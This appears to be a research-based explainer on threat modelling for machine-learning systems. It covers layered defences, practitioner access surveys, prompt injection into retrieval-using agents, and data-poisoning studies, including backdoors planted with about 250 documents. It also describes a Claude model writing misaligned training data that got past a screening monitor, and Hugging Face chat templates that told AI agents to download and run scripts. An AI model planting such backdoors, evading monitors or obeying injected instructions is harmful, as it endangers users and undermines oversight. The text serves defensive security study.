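A team can learn little from a description of the model alone, as Facebook's spam defence shows. Apruzzese and colleagues call its four layers automation, access, activity and application, and only the last contains the classifiers that judge content. Suppose a spammer has stolen a perfect copy of the classifier that detects nudity, and has made a pornographic picture that is certain to get past it. In a research paper, this attacker would count as having perfect knowledge, but the spammer would still have to get past the other three layers.

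The picture does not affect the first three layers, which look for scripts, illegitimate access and abnormal behaviour. The automation layer stops scripts, and so blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need. The layers also share information, so an account that one layer rates as slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit from another. A further component then decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or wait, so the same post can get different responses on different days.

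Some invented figures show the effect. Say that a spam post has a 20% chance of passing the automation layer, 50% for access, 30% for activity and 10% for application, and that the chances are independent (in reality they would not be). Of 1,000 posts,

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 3

appear on the site. The stolen classifier raises the last chance to 100%, and 30 posts appear. Now take a spammer who knows nothing about the classifier but buys old, genuine-looking accounts and posts by hand, passing each of the first three layers 90% of the time. About 73 of this spammer's 1,000 posts appear. In this example good accounts are worth more than perfect knowledge of the classifier, and a defender who spent the whole budget on a robust classifier would have missed the better-placed attacker.

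One of the paper's reviewers objected that millions of ordinary users upload pictures every day, so a spammer need not look unusual. The reply was that a single spam post earns very little, so spammers have to post a great deal, which makes them look unusual, and few would find it worthwhile to imitate an ordinary user patiently. That is convincing for people selling counterfeit sunglasses, but it doesn't cover someone who wants to humiliate a former partner with one picture. That person posts once, by hand, from a real account, and the classifier may be the only obstacle. Whether a robust classifier is worth using therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as their access.

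Another reviewer argued that a defence may reasonably assume attackers can only send queries, but it should still work if they know what the defence is. Facebook's layers slowed spammers down partly by confusing them, but a team should not count on that confusion to last.

### What companies let outsiders reach

Grosse and colleagues recruited their 271 practitioners between 21 April and 6 July 2023 through social media, personal contacts and online communities. The participants worked directly with AI models or data and were not paid for taking part. In an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions, they rated the training data, the model, its outputs and other parts of the system as "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" or "not accessible at all". Participants with several projects answered for only one.

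| What third parties could reach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs only | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Training data | 6.6% |
| Training data and live inputs (needed for a backdoor) | 4.7% |
| Live inputs and the model (white-box evasion) | 4.1% |
| Live inputs but not the model (black-box evasion) | 34.6% |

Of the respondents, 71.6% said that their training data was closed to third parties. More than a third allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Most of the black-box evasion attacks with a stated number of queries worked in that range.

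Papers on poisoning fitted practice even less well. Grosse and colleagues took 16 of them from an earlier review and found that 13 let the attacker alter 10 to 30% of the training data, while the other three allowed more. They compared this with the share of training data that respondents took from public sources. About 30% of respondents took none and 20% took less than a tenth, while fewer than 10.7% took a share in the range used by most of the papers.

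That last figure is uncertain because the questionnaire offered "10%-15%" and then "25%-50%", so a respondent at 20% had no answer to tick and the researchers had to estimate. A company that takes 20% of its data from the web does not face an attacker who controls all of those pages, so the papers' assumption was probably rarer in practice than the survey suggests. However, an attacker may need far less than 10% of the data.

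The small percentages represent very few people. The 4.1% is 11 respondents, and even a random sample of this size would leave the true figure anywhere from about 2% to 6%. This sample was not random, and it leaned heavily towards Europe and North America. Including the 68 people who skipped at least one of the four main access questions also lowers the percentages. Without them, the share allowing only queries and outputs rises from 32.8% to about 44%. Because the researchers grouped a company's clients with its employees, the figures may also miss attackers who sign up as customers.

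The survey found no significant link between how much respondents knew about security, or AI security in particular, and how much access they gave. Perhaps the product usually determines the access, since a translation service has to accept queries whereas a fault detector inside a factory does not. But many companies may also have set the access without considering attackers. A team at such a company may be able to remove some of it with little effort.

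### Rented models, web pages and tools

Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so their figures are weak evidence about the systems many teams have since built on someone else's language model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems and found that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models instead of adjusting the weights. Such a team can't say who has access to the training data, because its supplier collected it.

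The choice of supplier also determines who can read the weights. If the team builds on a model that anyone can download, an attacker can download it too and gain the kind of access that only 4.1% of respondents gave in 2023. If the team rents a closed model, neither the team nor the attacker can read its weights. NIST warns that attackers can develop a hostile prompt on an open model and then use it against a closed one, so a closed model gives less protection than it seems to.

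NIST also lists "resource control" as a capability for attackers of language-model systems, but not for attackers of older models. This is the ability to change documents or web pages that a model will read while it is running. Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents for each question and adds them to the model's input. The model receives its instructions and these documents through the same channel, which makes prompt injection possible. An attacker who can write something that the system will retrieve doesn't need to know anything about the model, query it or have access to its training data.

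How much harm this can do depends on what the model can do next, and agents can do more and more. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, taken from public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to tools. Over that period, tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Most supported medium-stakes tasks such as file editing, but some handled financial transactions. Software development made up 90% of the downloads, so the figures describe coding agents far better than customer service agents, and they exclude companies' private tools.

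An agent can also give its access to people whose text it reads. Suppose the shop adds an agent that reads new reviews and refunds customers who report a broken product. If the wording of a review can steer the agent, customers can issue refunds, even though the access table doesn't give them that power. The shop can find these routes by pairing every source the agent reads with every tool it can use. If the agent reads three sources (reviews, emails and suppliers' web pages) and has four tools (for issuing refunds, sending messages, editing product pages and looking up orders), there are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs to check. Removing its ability to edit product pages leaves nine.

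Human checks limit the damage if they come early enough. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, but an agent could issue several refunds in ten steps. NIST suggests treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the rest of the application accordingly. The shop might let the agent pay refunds of up to $20 and have staff approve anything larger. An attacker who planted an instruction could still take $20 at a time, so the shop would also need a daily limit.

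## How much a poisoner must control

Most of the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues checked let the attacker alter 10 to 30% of the training data. For the online shop, which gets 5,000 reviews a week, that would mean 500 to 1,500 fake reviews a week. The shop could put poisoning near the bottom of its list of threats if attacks needed that much, but later experiments needed far less, at least for backdoors. The amount depends on how the attacker gets in and what they want the model to do.

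### Six ways in

An attacker can reach the training data, or a model before its use, at six main points, and a different defence acts at each.

| Entry point | Who could use it | Defence that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Public web data | Anyone who can edit a page, post a comment or buy a lapsed web address | Provenance: checking files against fingerprints taken at collection, and trusting pages less if strangers can write on them |
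| User feedback | Customers, or one person posing as many | Access limits: a cap on what each account can add |
| Labelling staff | A bribed or planted labeller | Several labellers for each item, and a signed record of who set each label |
| Fine-tuning data | A contractor or data supplier | Filtering, and test training on the new data mixed with the team's own |
| Downloaded models | Whoever trained the model or hosts the file | Signatures, checks on the supplier, and tests before use |
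| Clients in federated learning | Any participating device or organisation | A limit on how far one client can move the model |

In federated learning, many phones or hospitals each train a copy of a model on their own data and send only the changes in its weights to a central server, which averages them. The server can't filter the data because it never receives it. Suppose nine hospitals send a change of 0.1 for some weight and a tenth sends 100. The average is 10.09, but the median is still 0.1, so using the median instead largely removes the tenth hospital's influence.

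How much data an attacker must control also depends on their aim. They may want general damage (a model that is worse at everything), a targeted error (a wrong answer on one chosen input, such as the seller's own review) or a backdoor. General damage usually takes the most data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that neural networks tolerate a lot of random label noise, and cites targeted errors and backdoors that took only 0.001% of the data, or one example in 100,000. General damage is also easier to notice because it lowers the model's test score, while a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one.

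### The case against worrying

Raff and colleagues argued in 2023 that poisoning is too unlikely to justify the cost of a robust model. Their risk table gives poisoning a large cost but a probability of about zero, whatever the attacker knows, so the risk is also about zero. The probability is their own judgement, and their conclusion depends almost entirely on it. If a poisoned model would cost a company $1 million, the risk is $100 a year when the annual chance of poisoning is one in 10,000, and $10,000 a year when it is one in 100.

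They gave three main reasons for the low figure:

- An attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere.
- A team can prevent poisoning by overseeing its data, which means knowing who labels it and how, and can go back to an older version of the data if necessary.
- Attackers usually have easier ways to get what they want.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found in 2022 that people could not reliably protect themselves from facial recognition by subtly altering the photos they post online. The company trains its model after the photos are posted, so it can adapt to the alterations, and most poisoners have the same disadvantage.

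Raff and colleagues looked for real cases and found no convincing example of poisoning, but they excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, which ruled out Tay. They classified two of their eight case studies as poisoning, although nobody changed any training data in either. One was a printed patch on a hat that hides the wearer's face from a recognition system, and the other was a leak of a facial-recognition company's data and code.

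They argued against robust models but still recommended cheaper defences against poisoning: signing each example together with its label, giving each item to several labellers, and keeping old versions for rollback. Once examples are signed, an attacker can't change stored data unnoticed and has to alter an example before anyone labels it, get a job as a labeller, or both. Even then, the attacker can affect only new data. This is good advice for a team that collects and labels its own data, whether or not the probability is really close to zero.

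### The same 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) casts serious doubt on the idea that poisoning takes a lot of data. It reports what were then the largest experiments on poisoning during pretraining, a language model's first and longest stage of training. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

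Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each document began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger phrase. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

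The test compared the models' outputs on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, by measuring perplexity, which rises as text becomes less probable. A rise of 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, that is

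- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model, and
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest.

If success depended on the share, the largest model would have needed 0.0035% as well, which is 9.1 million tokens or about 5,400 documents.

A second set of experiments used a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, but the attack needed more of them when many fell into the same batch (the set of examples processed between two updates of the weights). The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

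The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. That is 5 to 9% of a dataset of 1,000 examples, but only 0.05 to 0.09% of one with 100,000.

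### A count in the threat model

If an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, adding clean data doesn't protect the model, and each new data source gives the attacker another way to insert them. In that case, a team that writes "an attacker would need 1% of our data" in its threat model will wrongly think it becomes safer as the dataset grows.

Suppose the shop runs the simulation described earlier and finds that 60 fakes are enough to move a seller's product to the top. The shop stops training if more than 1% of the week's reviews look suspicious. With 5,000 reviews a week, the limit is 50, so this rule would stop the attack. A year later the shop gets 50,000 reviews a week, which raises the limit to 500, and the same 60 fakes would not trigger the rule.

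A count is also easier to turn into a defence, because attackers pay per account, page or bribe. If the shop lets each of the seller's 50 accounts contribute one review to a training run, the seller can add 50 fakes, ten fewer than the attack needs. If the shop allows two reviews per account, the seller can add 100, which is enough.

The shop should measure how many poisoned examples an attack needs on its own system and not copy the figure of 250, which applies to long documents and one simple behaviour. In the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate (how far each example moves the weights) fell. The percentage of data poisoned may still matter for some kinds of training. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) mentions 2023 work by Rando and Tramèr on preference data, in which people choose the better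 of two answers. In that work, poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every harmful request.

Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned examples. Making a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but an attacker might prefer to make a coding model insert security holes only when writing code for one particular company. They also did not test models above 13 billion parameters, and they added the poison to the training sets themselves, so they did not test whether an attacker could get it there.

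### What a place in the dataset costs

An outsider must first get the poison into the dataset. Carlini and colleagues worked out what this would have cost in 2022, when they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Many image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright kept the maintainers from distributing the pictures. Each team using such a dataset downloaded the pictures itself, sometimes long after the maintainers had compiled the list. By then some of the domains had expired, and anyone could buy them and put different pictures at the same addresses.

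For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of either the LAION-400M or the COYO-700M dataset. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they studied. Older datasets were cheaper to poison because more of their domains had expired and could be bought.

Datasets built from regular snapshots of a site, such as Wikipedia, have another weakness. Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but its official snapshot copied articles in a predictable order. A vandal could therefore edit an article just before it was copied, and the edit would stay in the dataset after volunteers had removed it from the site.

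Both problems have inexpensive remedies. Maintainers can publish a hash (a short fingerprint) of every file, and teams can discard any file that no longer matches, which stops the $60 attack. Six of the ten datasets adopted this check. The check also discards good images that have only been resized or otherwise harmlessly changed, and, like a signature, it can't show that a picture was clean to begin with. For snapshots, a random order or a delay gives volunteers time to undo the damage.

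A newer study looks at the comment sections of ordinary websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a language model's training data. They used 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for language models, and planted the comments only in their own copies of the pages. Of the pages, 3.4% had comments. When software reduced the pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived, and 5.5% of those were on pages that then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

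0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.00134,

or about 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated commenting. Most of those pages have no comment section at all, so the attacker would actually post only about 6,300 comments.

That makes the attack look easier than it probably is, because the figure of 250 comes from documents averaging 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. When Graf and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model, the smallest dose they tried was 0.001% of the training tokens. For their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters and about 52 billion training tokens, this comes to 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 surviving comments. An attacker would have to post about a quarter of a million comments for that many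 to survive. A smaller dose might also work, but they didn't test one. They point out that websites may also have bot protections that don't show in a saved page, and that other developers' filters could be stricter or looser than the set they used.

Whether poison reaches the training data also depends on its content. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the study, this rewriting removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. Placing poison in advertisements failed completely, because the plain text that crawlers extract doesn't include ads.

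The existing filters judge each page as a whole, so a hostile comment is more likely to pass if it appears under a good article. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers extract comments separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page from different dates. Website owners can help by requiring a login and limiting how often each user posts. Most teams that buy or download a language model cannot take any of these steps themselves, but they can ask whether the supplier does.

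### What later training removes

A poisoned model usually goes through more training before anyone uses it. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean training weakened the backdoors by very different amounts. When they continued pretraining Pythia on ordinary text for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor faded slowly. In one of these tests, the clean training also stopped phrases that merely resembled the trigger from setting off the backdoor, so a tester would be less likely to find it by accident.

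Fine-tuning had a stronger effect. Llama models that had received all their poison at the start almost completely lost the backdoor after 100,000 clean examples. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia.

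But those examples directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour. Ordinary safety training might also counter a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, since it teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It would be much less likely to affect a backdoor that recommends a particular supplier's products, because no one would think to include examples that oppose that behaviour.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors that lasted longer. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and the models later learned to work as command-line agents. One of the two poison designs produced a backdoor that survived several stages of clean training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, while the other produced a much weaker one. An attack counted as successful if the hostile output appeared at least once in 32 attempts, so a single attempt would fail more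 often. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean ones, and the hostile output almost never appeared without the trigger.

The experiment answers part of the question about complex behaviour, but it used a poisoned share of 0.1%, more than 600 times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. It doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a lasting backdoor in an agent.

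Graf and colleagues got a more reassuring result with a different kind of poison, comments that praised one brand over its rival and contained no trigger. At the highest dose, their largest model preferred the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after clean instruction tuning. Most teams fine-tune anyway, so they get this protection without extra work, but the results vary too much for a team to count fine-tuning as a defence against backdoors.

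### Data that passes screening

Raff and colleagues relied on oversight to keep poison out. Signatures and multiple labellers work for data that a team handles itself. For web text and purchased datasets, oversight mostly means screening, in which software or a language model examines each example and removes suspicious ones.

The higher a filter's catch rate, the more examples an attacker must submit to get enough of them through. If 250 must get through, the attacker has to submit 2,500 against a filter that catches 90%, and 25,000 against one that catches 99%. This is a good reason to combine a filter with a cap on each source. But these figures hold only if the attacker keeps sending the same kind of example.

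Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tested an attacker that adapts in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They instructed one of the company's Claude models to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in broadly harmful ways. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen real training data, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

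The test was deliberately one-sided, since an outside supplier would not normally have the monitor to practise on, and screening is only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. But a supplier who can submit batches, learn which examples the buyer rejected and try again can gain the same advantage more slowly. A buyer can reduce this advantage by limiting resubmissions, giving no reasons for a rejection, and keeping a second check secret from suppliers. Provenance also matters more, because a buyer who can't fully trust a filter needs to know who wrote the data.

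Clarke and colleagues found that poison can look harmless even to someone who trains a model on it. They told Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it wrote contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, and it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

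This depends partly on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's traits, even from unrelated text, provided that both started from the same weights. But a small classifier of handwritten digits showed the same pattern without subliminal learning. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training on these and some correctly labelled images of other digits, the classifier misread 9.8% of those other digits as 7 when they had a patch. After the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, this rose to 60.5%.

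The clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the training can't separate their effects, and it mostly links German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model, where *L* is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

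*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)).

*n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%, without clean data. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, *L* is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. The real experiment gave 0% and 72%.

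So a count is necessary but not always sufficient. With 100,000 clean lists, the German backdoor took about 500 poisoned ones to appear. This need not contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data made little difference, because their fine-tuning datasets already contained similar examples without the trigger, which provided a contrast from the start. In the harmful-request experiments, these were refused requests, equal in number to the poisoned ones. In the German experiments, they were ordinary questions answered in English.

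The language-model experiments used two small models, datasets the researchers built for the purpose, and mostly the same trigger. The effect on harmful behaviour was also smaller. The researchers used examples of a model cheating at its tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When clean examples made up four-fifths of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%, but it stayed at 4.5% under a normal instruction, which a tester would be likely to use.

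A filter that looks for German, or for anything else about the trait, would find nothing in lists of numbers. Training a test model on a supplier's batch alone could make a poisoned batch look safe, so a team should mix the batch with its own data first. If each supplier's data carries a distinctive tag or template, that feature could become the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing the data, though they haven't tested this.

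Rollback becomes harder too. Suppose the shop buys a poisoned batch in January, trains on it and sees nothing wrong. In June it adds a large set of its own clean reviews, and the backdoor appears. If the shop undoes only the June change, the backdoor stops working, but the poisoned examples remain and it can work again the next time someone adds clean data. To remove it, the shop has to trace the bad examples to the January batch and retrain without them, which requires provenance records as well as old versions. For a pretrained language model, this could mean retraining from scratch.

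### Easier routes

Raff and colleagues make a stronger case that attackers usually have easier routes. In their example, someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis would find it far easier to alter the medical record than to fool the model that reads the scans. In the shop's attack tree, too, a stolen login was much cheaper than poisoning.

The comparison changes as a team closes the other routes, as it did for the shop. Raff and colleagues expect this to happen more widely. They say that if companies improve only their standard security, attacks on the model will eventually take the least effort.

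For some people, poisoning is already the easiest attack. A website owner who objects to AI companies collecting their pages can serve the crawlers bad text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines two public tools for this: Poison Fountain, a service that supplies the text, and Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in pages of machine-generated prose. These people want to damage the model itself, so stealing a user's login would not help them.

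Other attackers may choose poisoning because it reaches many victims at once. Raff and colleagues make an exception for companies whose models become part of their customers' software, and describe a hacker who poisons such a model to attack everyone who uses it. They also make exceptions for banks, where a successful attack pays well, and governments, whose enemies have the resources to try everything. A small company that fine-tunes a supplier's model may not belong to any of these groups, but it will still receive a poisoned model if someone poisons the supplier's.

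## Telling likely attacks from possible ones

The seller with the poor product could poison the shop's training data, steal a login, disguise a review or bribe a labeller. The shop can't defend against every possible attack, so it has to judge which ones the seller would probably choose. The likelihood of an attack depends on what the attacker would gain, how much money, time and skill it would take, how easily they might get caught, and whether an easier attack would achieve the same thing.

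### What the seller would choose

For an attacker who wants money, most of this fits into one sum:

expected profit = (chance of success × gain) − cost − (chance of getting caught × loss if caught)

Suppose a week at the top of the page is worth $2,000 to the seller, and getting caught means losing an account worth $3,000. The costs below come from the shop's attack tree. The prices and percentages are invented.

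| Route | Cost | Chance of success | Chance of getting caught | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | $200 | 60% | 20% | $400 |
| Evasive review | $300 | 50% | 5% | $550 |
| Poisoning | $1,000 | 40% | 10% | −$500 |

The stolen login is the cheapest route, but the seller does better with an evasive review because they are less likely to get caught. Poisoning loses money. If the top spot were worth $5,000, poisoning would bring in $700, but the seller still wouldn't choose it because a stolen login would bring in $2,200. So an attack can be possible, and even profitable, but still unlikely if the attacker has a better option.

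The likelihood of an attack in a given year also depends on how many people could attempt one. If the shop has 2,000 sellers, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of trying to poison the model this year, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86%. For a factory that takes data from three suppliers, each with the same one in 1,000 chance of trying, it is 0.3%.

The calculation works badly for attackers who don't want money. Nobody can put a money value on what a moderator with a grudge gains, and the moderator may not care about getting caught. To judge how likely such an attack is, the shop can use little more than how many people have the access and how they left their jobs.

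### From likelihood to a decision

Apruzzese and colleagues build this reasoning into what they call cost-driven threat modelling. It has three steps:

1. Weigh the attacker's benefit against the attacker's cost. A high benefit at a low cost makes an attack very likely, and a low benefit at a high cost makes it unlikely. If both are high or both are low, the attack is likely.
2. Combine the likelihood with the damage to get the risk. It is high if both are high, low if both are low, and mild otherwise.
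3. Compare the risk with the cost of a defence. The answer is yes for a cheap defence against a high risk, no for an expensive defence against a low one, and maybe for the rest.

A team that follows this order can't justify a defence by the damage alone. It also has to estimate the attacker's gain and its own loss separately, since the two often differ widely. The seller might make $2,000 from an attack that costs the shop $20,000 in lost trust.

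The scheme grades each attack by itself, so it doesn't account for an attacker's better options. With $5,000 at stake, it would rate poisoning as likely because poisoning pays, even though two other routes pay better. Elsewhere in the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues warn that a sophisticated attack is unrealistic if a simpler one would reach the same goal. A team should therefore grade all the routes to a goal together.

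Researchers often leave out the human part of the cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 research papers and found that 27% did not mention economics, and that those that did measure cost often ignored time and expertise. They quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued in 2022 that the expensive part for a criminal is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable pattern, rather than calculating how to fool a model.

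### What phishers did to get past a detector

The phishing study mentioned earlier tested this view against real attacks. The detector, a set of image classifiers, passed the pages it was unsure about to human analysts. In July 2022, 9,174 of these pages imitated one of the 40 most commonly targeted sites. The researchers checked about half of them before they had their 100 evasive pages.

The most common trick, found on 25 pages, was to change the style of the company's name. Phishers blurred the logo on 23 pages, cropped it or other content on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages used more than one trick, since the counts for all eleven add up to 147. Phishers have used several of these tricks for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image. Apruzzese and colleagues found nothing to suggest that the phishers had used gradients, though they admit that only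 the attacker could say for certain.

The sample contains only pages that the detector couldn't classify with confidence. Analysts never saw the pages it confidently classified as benign, so the study would have missed anyone who used gradients successfully. It shows that simple tricks were common at one company in one month and worked well enough to make the detector uncertain, but it can't rule out more sophisticated attacks.

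### What 320 queries cost

Query counts, which many researchers use to measure the effort an attack takes, can be misleading. Four teams got perfect scores in the 2021 phishing competition. The winners used the fewest queries, 320, but they were two people and sent their last entry on day 42. The third-placed contestant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12.

The winners therefore saved 288 queries but took up to 72 more person-days (84 against 12), or up to a quarter of a day per query saved. The true figure is probably lower, because the winners waited to see how the others were doing. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries but probably put in little human effort, since it had automated them.

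The winners' effort to save queries made sense because the rules rewarded a low count. A criminal would put in that much effort to save a query only if each one carried a real risk, as it might on Facebook, where the outer layers of defence block rapid repeated attempts. A defender who limits queries adds the most to an attacker's effort when the limit forces a person to do work that a script would otherwise do.

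### Eight cases described as real

If attackers prefer cheap methods, there should be few genuine cases of the elaborate ones. Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world attacks in 2023. They took most of them from the case studies in ATLAS and added some well-known papers that claimed to be practical. They had six reasons for doubting that such a case showed a serious risk:

- The attacker had an easier way to the same end.
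- The attack would not have given a real attacker what they wanted.
- Ordinary measures outside machine learning would largely have prevented it.
- It took place in a purely academic setting, with tidy data and no full system.
- Researchers carried it out realistically but without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to.
- Somebody reported the weakness to the victim, who acted on it, and no one has confirmed a criminal use.

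| Case | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|
| Malware containing strings that an antivirus product trusts | Reported to the victim |
| Copying a translation service by querying it | Academic; no clear attacker; covers one language pair out of thousands |
| A facial-recognition company's exposed data and code | Reported to the victim |
| A printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | Academic; easier ways exist; the patch attracts attention |
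| Imitating a company's spam filter to find messages that pass | Reported to the victim; other layers still worked |
| Stolen photos and deepfakes that fooled a Chinese tax office's face check | Ordinary measures would have helped |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | None |
| A sound that fools a voice-recognition login | Academic; ordinary measures would have helped; impractical for a real attacker |

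The tax fraud was the only clear crime with a known loss, which was $77 million. The fraudsters attacked the model by giving it a convincing fake face. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or in-person registration as a better check than a robust model.

Two of the six reasons have little to do with likelihood. If ordinary measures would have stopped an attack, a team can learn which defence to choose, but the attack is no less likely against a system without those measures. And a criminal might have used a weakness if nobody had reported it in time. In the antivirus case, anyone could buy the product and take it apart, and Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model was one of the few workable solutions.

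The review also excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, which might have ruled out most of the tricks in the phishing study. It is good evidence that publicly known elaborate attacks were rare by 2023, but much weaker evidence of how often people fooled models by simple means.

### Attacks recorded in 2026

More evidence has appeared since, much of it from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models from two attackers, with 2,428 downloads in total. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and one person can download a file several times or never open it.

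All five files were in a format that people use to run language models on their own computers. Each file contained a chat template, a small program that prepares each prompt before the model reads it. One attacker hid a remote-control program in two of the files and later changed their templates so that the model would output a request for users to run a command that unpacked the program. In the other three, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template add an instruction for AI agents to download and run a script.

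All five are confirmed cases of poisoning, of which Raff and colleagues could find none in 2023. The three with a trigger phrase are also backdoors. But the attackers edited only the text around the model, which takes far less effort than poisoning its training data or altering its weights.

How likely a team is to face this attack depends on where it gets its models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) lists five affected files, at least four of which had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone had altered the model to stop it refusing requests. A team that downloads only from the original developers would have avoided them. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but one was still available on another site, Ollama.

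Other attackers on these sites exploited users' trust in what they download, rather than trying to change a model's behaviour. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports that the security company Acronis found 575 malicious add-ons for the OpenClaw agent, published from 13 accounts. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, describes pages that lead players to password-stealing software.

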